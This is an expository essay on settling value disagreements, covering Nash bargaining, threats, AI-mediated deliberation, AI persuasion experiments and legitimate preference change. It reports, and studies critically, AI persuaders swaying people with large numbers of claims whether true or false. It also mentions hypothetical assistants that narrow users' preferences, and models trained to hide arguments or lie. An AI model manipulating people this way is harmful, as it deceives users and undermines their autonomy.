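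In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that gives the largest product when people's gains are multiplied together, with each gain measured against having no deal. Suppose a captain will pay Ana and Ben 100 coins to raise a wreck together, provided they agree how to share the money, and that they value every coin equally. If neither has other work, Nash's solution gives them 50 each, because 50 × 50 is larger than the product of any other split. Now suppose somebody else has offered Ana 40 coins for the same week. Her gain is now only what she gets above 40, so the product is largest when she takes 70 and Ben takes 30. The offer earns Ana 20 extra coins at Ben's expense, even though she never accepts it.

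Nash's rule has a big advantage over adding up scores, because it doesn't require comparing one person's scores with another's. If we double all of Chloe's scores, every product doubles and the same deal wins. On the island, if the Split is what happens without a deal, the Hidden City with a day of rest gains one point for Ana, one for Ben and three for Chloe, so the product of their gains is 3. Without the day of rest, the Hidden City's product is 0, because Chloe gains nothing. Somebody loses under each of the other plans, so the Hidden City with a day of rest wins among the settlers' six plans.

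But it wins only because they would get the Split if they failed to agree. If Ana and Ben could build the Hidden City without Chloe's consent, they would have no reason to offer her a day of rest. If the island stayed wild until all three agreed, Ana would already have her 10 and could refuse every deal. Nash's rule doesn't require comparing the strength of people's feelings, but its result depends on what each person can do without the others, which is largely a matter of power. A landowner who can wait a year will get better terms from a labourer who has to eat this week. Both gain from the deal, but that doesn't show that its terms are fair or that no other arrangement would be better overall.

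Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that timing matters, because the same people using the same rule could reach very different bargains before and after they became rich. At present, some people might be content with a comfortable share and leave much of the rest to others. Once they had all the comforts they wanted, they might value each further gain as much as the last and be much harder to satisfy.

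### Threats

If the result depends on what happens without a deal, people can gain by making that outcome worse for the other side. Suppose Ana has no other job, but convinces Ben that she will burn down his hut if he refuses her terms. The fire would cause him to lose 40 coins and her to lose 10. Under Nash's rule, she now gets 65 coins for raising the wreck and he gets 35. She doesn't have to burn the hut, but Ben is still 15 coins poorer than he would have been if she couldn't threaten him.

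Threats can target people's moral concerns as well as their property. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he gives in, he loses resources he could have used to help them. In both cases, he is likely to think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. He may still agree, because giving in is better for him than refusing, but his agreement doesn't mean that the bargain has improved the world by his standard.

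Moorhouse and MacAskill think threats could seriously endanger a future that relies on trade. On many moral views, terrible things count for more than good things of the same size, and they may also take fewer resources to produce. Threats carried out with even a small fraction of the world's resources could then cancel much of the good that trade achieved. People with better values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to those with fewer scruples. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied the problem deeply and that little public research exists, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

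Ord describes a milder version, in which someone who thinks animals don't matter starts eating meat hoping that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord isn't very worried, because if such offers made things worse overall, people would stop making them. That is a good answer when the vegetarian makes the first move, but it is less reassuring about Alice, who can threaten Bob without waiting for an offer. If Bob adopted a policy of never giving in, Alice would gain little by threatening him, but he would have to keep to it even while she was hurting animals.

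Unbreakable contracts could make this worse. A machine that lets Victoria rely on Paul's promise could also let Alice prove that she will carry out her threat, unless the law forbids it. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that it would last. Such a system would also have to tell threats from ordinary offers. Suppose Ben says he will cut down a wood unless Ana pays him. If he was going to build houses there, he is offering to give up something he wants, and Ana may be glad to pay. If he has no use for the land and only wants to frighten her, it is extortion. He might use the same words in both cases, so a judge would have to know what he would have done if Ana had not cared about trees.

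## What AI mediation and persuasion do to disagreement

A bargain can leave people's desires unchanged. Machines can also address the disagreement itself, by helping people understand one another or by persuading them to change their views. Some conflicts can end only if somebody's desires change, so it matters how often these methods change people's minds and whether the changes last. Researchers have tested both methods on thousands of people.

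### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator on 5,734 people in Britain. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom they credited with the idea that rational people will come to agree if they discuss a question under ideal conditions.

In a typical session, five people considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to one another. Each privately wrote a paragraph giving an opinion and reasons for it. One language model drafted many possible group statements from these paragraphs, and a second predicted how each person would rank the drafts. The machine then treated the predicted rankings as votes and combined them using a rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The participants ranked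 the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The machine drafted new statements in response, and the participants voted again.

To compare the machine with people, the team chose one member of each of 75 other groups to act as mediator. These mediators got some training and were promised a bonus if their statements were popular. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer on average, but participants still agreed with them more after the team controlled for length. Professional mediators might have done better than these amateurs, though the machine took only seconds.

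The team also measured how divided the groups were by subtracting the percentage of members on the smaller side of a question from the percentage on the larger side. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. After mediation the average score rose by about eight points, roughly equivalent to one person switching to the majority in every fifth group. The score didn't change in groups whose members read one another's opinions but got no group statement. Groups also came closer together when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the benefit may come from having a good mediator, human or machine.

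People can agree on a statement without changing their views. Participants reported that their view had not changed in 60% of cases, and that it had moved towards the group's in 30%. Yet in 67% of cases they chose the group's final statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view. So in at least a quarter of cases, participants preferred the group's words to their own even though their view had not changed. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because it describes a "settled disagreement" fairly. Ana, Ben and Chloe could all endorse a statement that the island means something different to each of them, and be no closer to choosing a plan.

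When people changed their views, they moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The machine didn't obviously cause this by ignoring dissenters. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions got 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

The team then recruited 200 people who resembled the British population and gave them nine questions over three weekly sessions. Opinions shifted in a consistent direction on five of the questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit didn't move. The team surveyed participants immediately before and after the discussions, so the results can't show whether the changes lasted.

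The team behind the machine repeated its main results with several sets of participants, but no independent group seems to have done so. The machine has also drawn criticism. A blog post, *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), reports that Habermas thought the researchers had misunderstood his theory. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a similar objection from Volpe, who argues that Habermas never said discussion should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, complains that the machine gives people a secondary role. This seems fair, since participants write to the machine and never to each other, although human mediators also commonly talk with each side privately.

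*AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes* (Cohen and Kugelberg, 2025) suggests that participants may trust the machine because they misunderstand how its designers set it up, including how it ranks statements. Those choices make a difference. A later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce popular statements, and that a different voting rule could give minorities more influence. An earlier version of the machine compared several rules, from weighing everyone's preferences equally to considering only the most dissatisfied member. So somebody still has to decide how an AI mediator should combine people's rankings, which is what the settlers couldn't agree on.

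### Better discussion without more agreement

In another experiment, where AI had a smaller role, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*) put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to get Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition in public. Before the discussion, people in some groups spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. The chatbot had instructions not to push them towards either side. People in other groups answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

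An AI judge then scored each relevant message in the discussions for qualities such as giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and trying to build consensus, and people checked a sample of its scores. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than groups that had written answers. These are small to moderate effects. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored higher than the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if the chatbot made no difference. The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed, and the chatbot made no clear difference in groups where everyone started on the same side.

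Better discussion didn't mean that people changed their minds more. On a seven-point scale, views moved by about the same amount in all the groups, with averages of 0.73 points in the chatbot groups, 0.76 in the writing groups and 0.79 in the video groups. Chatbot users did more of their rethinking before the discussion and less during it. The distance between the most opposed members of a group shrank most in the chatbot groups, by 0.56 points, but it also shrank by 0.37 points in groups that had only watched a video. Most of this narrowing therefore probably came from talking to other people.

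A discussion can also score highly without changing what either side wants. Ben and Chloe might each explain their reasons clearly, listen carefully and suggest sensible compromises, but Ben may still want a city and Chloe may still want the Congregation. They might now understand that they disagree about God rather than the height of the buildings. Knowing that is useful and may make them kinder to each other, but they would still have to decide what to do with the island.

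### Machines that argue for one side

A machine could try to end a disagreement quickly by arguing for one side. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test how well AI does this, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to.

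Talking to AI raised agreement with a policy by about 13 points more than a chat unrelated to politics did. Ordinary people raised it by about 5 points, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8 points, even though they had helped to choose the policies and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Some of them then studied their own conversations and practised against the AI that had beaten them, but still raised agreement by only about 10 points. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

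The AI won largely because it could write more. It wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Without these limits it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under them. Each kind of persuader's total number of claims predicted its persuasiveness better than its number of accurate claims did. Whether people thought a partner had made things up had almost no relation to how much of what the partner said was false.

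In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by 21. So AI can affect what people do as well as what they say, at least when very little money is involved.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, and 2,782 rated the policies again. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the appeal for donations, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new donation. If Chloe hired such a machine, Ben might favour the Congregation that evening and want his city again the following summer. Nobody in these experiments had to act on a new opinion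 at once, but if Ben signed away his land that evening, his old opinion would return too late to stop him.

The experiments also tested only single conversations, or a few on different topics. Someone who talks to the same persuasive AI every day might not return to her old view, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave this question to future research. Changes may also be slow to appear. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), some participants argued against their own position while an AI defended it. The paper suggests that the AI's eloquence may have hidden a change of mind at first, and that the change emerged later because people forgot the AI's arguments sooner than their own. This explanation is tentative, and too few people took part without AI for a good comparison over time.

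### Sour grapes

Even if persuasion did last, it might not resolve the disagreement. If a machine permanently persuaded Chloe to score the Split at 9, the Split would look better than before under every method of adding up scores or counting votes. But she might have changed her score only because she couldn't answer the machine's arguments.

In one of Aesop's fables, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used this story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which form when someone comes to want something less because they can't have it, without choosing to change or noticing why they did. The fox is no longer frustrated, but he has learned nothing about the grapes. Similarly, a woman whose village forbids girls to attend school may say sincerely that she never cared for books. If we judge her world by how well it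 satisfies her preferences, we will conclude that the ban did her no harm.

A person can also adjust to her circumstances deliberately. If Ana knows she will be living in the City, she might take up photographing rooftops in the hope of growing fond of them. That seems quite different from the fox's self-deception, although both come to prefer what they can get. Ana might also simply discover that she likes cities. One clue Elster discussed is what happens when the old option returns. If somebody lowered the branch and the fox wanted the grapes again, his dislike had probably been an adaptation. If he had once tasted them and found them sour, lowering the branch would make no difference.

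With AI, the system that satisfies people's preferences may also produce them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes an AI assistant that pursues a person's stated aim while gradually making her less able to revise it. Such an assistant could still reliably give her what she asks for.

Building a machine that never changes anyone's mind would not avoid the problem. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) points out that developers could train a model to have no effect on how people vote, but that training would reward it for hiding good arguments, or even lying, whenever the truth might change someone's vote. People also approve of many deliberate efforts to change what others want, such as the moral education and anti-smoking campaigns mentioned in *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026). So we need a way to tell which changes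 are acceptable.

### Marks of a legitimate change

One requirement is true information. If Chloe changes her mind because a machine falsely told her that Ben had secretly converted, nobody should count the change as a resolution. But true information isn't enough, because a speaker can mislead people by choosing which facts to mention. It also doesn't show why the listener changed her mind. In the persuasion experiments, false claims worked about as well as true ones, so even a person who heard only true claims may have been swayed by how many there were.

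*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses cases of "genuine" value change, in which the new preferences are no better informed or more rational than the old ones. A man who never wanted children may have a daughter and find that hardly anything else matters to him. He hasn't exactly discovered a fact he had overlooked, but few people would call the change illegitimate.

A second mark is that the person knows somebody is trying to influence her, and how. Participants in the Habermas Machine study knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, but people in the persuasion experiments didn't know whether their partner was human. A label alone may not protect anyone, because Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. A more demanding test is to explain the method afterwards and see whether the person keeps her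 new view. If Chloe learned that the machine had made so many claims because that persuades most people, she might want to go through them again slowly. The fox would have trouble passing this test, because it is hard to keep believing that grapes are sour after admitting that you decided they were because you couldn't reach them.

Reversibility seems to help too, but the word can mean two things. It can mean that the person could still go back, because she can still hear the other side and nobody punishes her for returning to it. Reversibility of this kind is a good safeguard against brainwashing. It can also mean that the change tends to wear off, like the effects in the persuasion experiments. This is reassuring about the person's freedom, but it also suggests that she didn't learn much. And many excellent changes, such as learning to read, are hard to undo.

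The last mark is the person's own endorsement, which we can ask for before or after the change. Endorsement afterwards is weak evidence by itself, because a successful manipulator, like the state in *Brave New World*, also produces it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes a proposal to judge changes by second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. By that standard, a smoker who wants to stop craving cigarettes would be better off without the craving. This works for the smoker, but a machine that could change Chloe's preferences might also change her second-order preferences.

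Endorsement beforehand is harder to fake, but requiring it can rule out good changes of mind. A slave owner in 1800 might have refused any conversation that could turn him against slavery. It seems more reasonable to ask people to approve a process in advance than to approve its result. Chloe might agree to spend a month in a city with a friend from her congregation, without knowing what she would think at the end. If she then came to like the Split, understood how it happened, remained free to change back and was still glad a year later, we would have good reason to believe the conflict had ended.

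Even so, these signs of a legitimate change don't define one. Someone who grew up under the Congregation and never heard of any other life has no earlier self who could have approved or refused. And when two signs conflict, we need some other way to decide. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI's designers need to know the mechanism behind a change before deciding which of a person's preferences to follow. Her earlier judgements may be the better guide if the later ones differ because she stopped considering all the information, but the later ones may be better if making the judgements helped her work out what she thought. Deciding which mechanisms are good requires a standard, though, and people can disagree about that too. When a child learns to question scripture, Ben may think she is being educated, while Chloe thinks she is being corrupted.

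### Designs that leave the disagreement visible

Given these difficulties, some designers don't try to end disagreements. Stray proposes that an AI asked about a controversial topic should aim for "maximum equal approval". This means that as many people as possible on each side would say the answer fairly includes their perspective, with equal approval from both sides.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, made this precise. They keep only the answers that are Pareto efficient, judged by each side's approval, and pick the one with the smallest gap between the two sides. They tested the idea on 20 American political issues with 7,434 people, who rated answers to questions based on real posts from the website Reddit. On their scale, 0 means strong disapproval, 0.5 is neutral and 1 is strong approval. These are some of the averages over all the issues:

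| Answer | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT arguing for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT arguing for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT giving a short paragraph to each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's ordinary answers show why the definition requires more than equal approval. The two sides liked these answers almost equally, but both liked the two-paragraph answers more. The two-paragraph answers came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and each side liked them only slightly less than answers that took its side.

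The averages hide some resistance. Conservatives' approval of the answer on abortion fell by 26 percentage points when it included the other side as well as their own, and liberals' approval of the answer on cutting police budgets fell by 14. One participant wrote about school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Every issue had an answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, but 0.60 is closer to neutral than to ordinary agreement, which counts as 0.75. Still, people who disagreed strongly about a policy often approved of the same description of their dispute. The settlers could at least all consult a machine like this, which would be better than each having one that the other two distrusted.

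Equal approval doesn't guarantee that an answer is right. If one side believes something false, that side may approve of a truthful answer less, and the designers would have to choose between truth and balance. Stray and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing issues that depend on values, such as whether to tax carbon, and leaving out purely factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing.

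Other systems report disagreement to decision-makers. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes software in which AI characters represent the groups that a policy would affect. The characters make proposals and object to one another's, and an objection stands if nobody answers it. If they can't agree, the software reports the disagreement as a finding rather than forcing a vote. It also gives the reasons behind each position and assesses the proposals by several sets of values, including the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. An official could then see who would lose from a dam and why they objected, as well as how many people favoured it.

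Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that a debate among simulated characters is no substitute for consulting the population. The characters may also agree too easily. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) calls this "artificial consensus" and attributes it partly to designers using the same model for every character. Using a different model for each point of view reduced the problem considerably. If a machine reported that imaginary versions of Ana, Ben and Chloe had settled their differences, the result might therefore mostly reflect the machine rather than the settlers.

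### Whether everyone will come to think alike

If most people get their information and advice from a few similar models, their opinions could become more alike even if nobody set out to persuade them. Conflicts would then become rarer, but this would have little to do with anyone having found a better world. Agreement would also be weaker evidence that a conclusion is right, since people who all asked the same chatbot didn't reach it independently.

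Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, compares chatbots to American television news in the 1950s and 1960s, when a few networks gave most people much the same account of the world. This kept politics moderate and pushed dissenters to the margins. Mihm expects AI to have a similar effect, because a model trained on vast amounts of text tends to produce the most likely answer. He cites a study in which people who discussed politics with chatbots moderated their views. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) cites a finding that the leading models reflect a relatively narrow set of human values.

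There is also some evidence that ordinary chatbots push people in the same direction. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which several models discussed politics with Americans and offered their own opinions, without being told to persuade them. People of all political orientations became more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. In the later study of 20 issues, liberals liked the ordinary answers of four of the five models more than conservatives did, so the models' leanings don't cancel out.

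Other results point the other way. The reflective chatbot that Li and colleagues tested did not change the direction or total size of people's opinion shifts. In the Habermas Machine's assembly, separate groups did shift the same way on several questions, but the team found no sign that bias in the machine's statements explained it. The models' leanings also vary by issue, and most of them pleased conservatives more on school vouchers, for example. People can also tell a model to argue for almost any side. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which AI talked people out of conspiracy theories and others in which it talked people into them. If rival campaigns use equally persuasive machines, the public might end up as divided as before, though the companies that supply the machines could still favour one side by deciding what the machines will argue for.

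The evidence for uniformity is therefore suggestive but thin. People's views can become more moderate without becoming identical, and a country of moderates can still contain many different ways of life. The experiments also lasted minutes or hours, while the worry is about people consulting the same few machines for decades. To test that, researchers would have to follow people who use AI heavily and people who rarely use it, and account for how the two groups already differ. A two-point shift after a single conversation would hardly matter if it faded within a month, but it could matter a great deal if daily conversations kept renewing it.

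### Conflicts the experiments left out

Almost all of these experiments asked strangers about public policy. Policy disputes usually combine two of the seven kinds of conflict, differing factual beliefs and ultimate values, and sometimes involve desires about how others live. Two people arguing about facial recognition may disagree about how many criminals it would catch and how much their privacy is worth. When one of them moves a point along the scale, the researchers can't tell whether the factual belief or the value changed. It may matter that opinions on Brexit didn't move, and that abortion was among the hardest issues on which to find an answer both sides approved of. But these are two issues from different studies, and the abortion study measured approval of AI answers, not whether people changed their minds.

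None of the experiments made participants divide a scarce medicine, share a holy hill or compete for first place, and none brought anyone together with a person who wanted them to suffer. Agreeing also had almost no consequences for the participants. A man can concede to four strangers online that the retirement age should rise, then close his laptop and carry on as before. He might be much harder to convince if he laid bricks for a living and their agreement decided when he could retire. The settlers are in the bricklayer's position, because they each have to live on whatever island they agree to.
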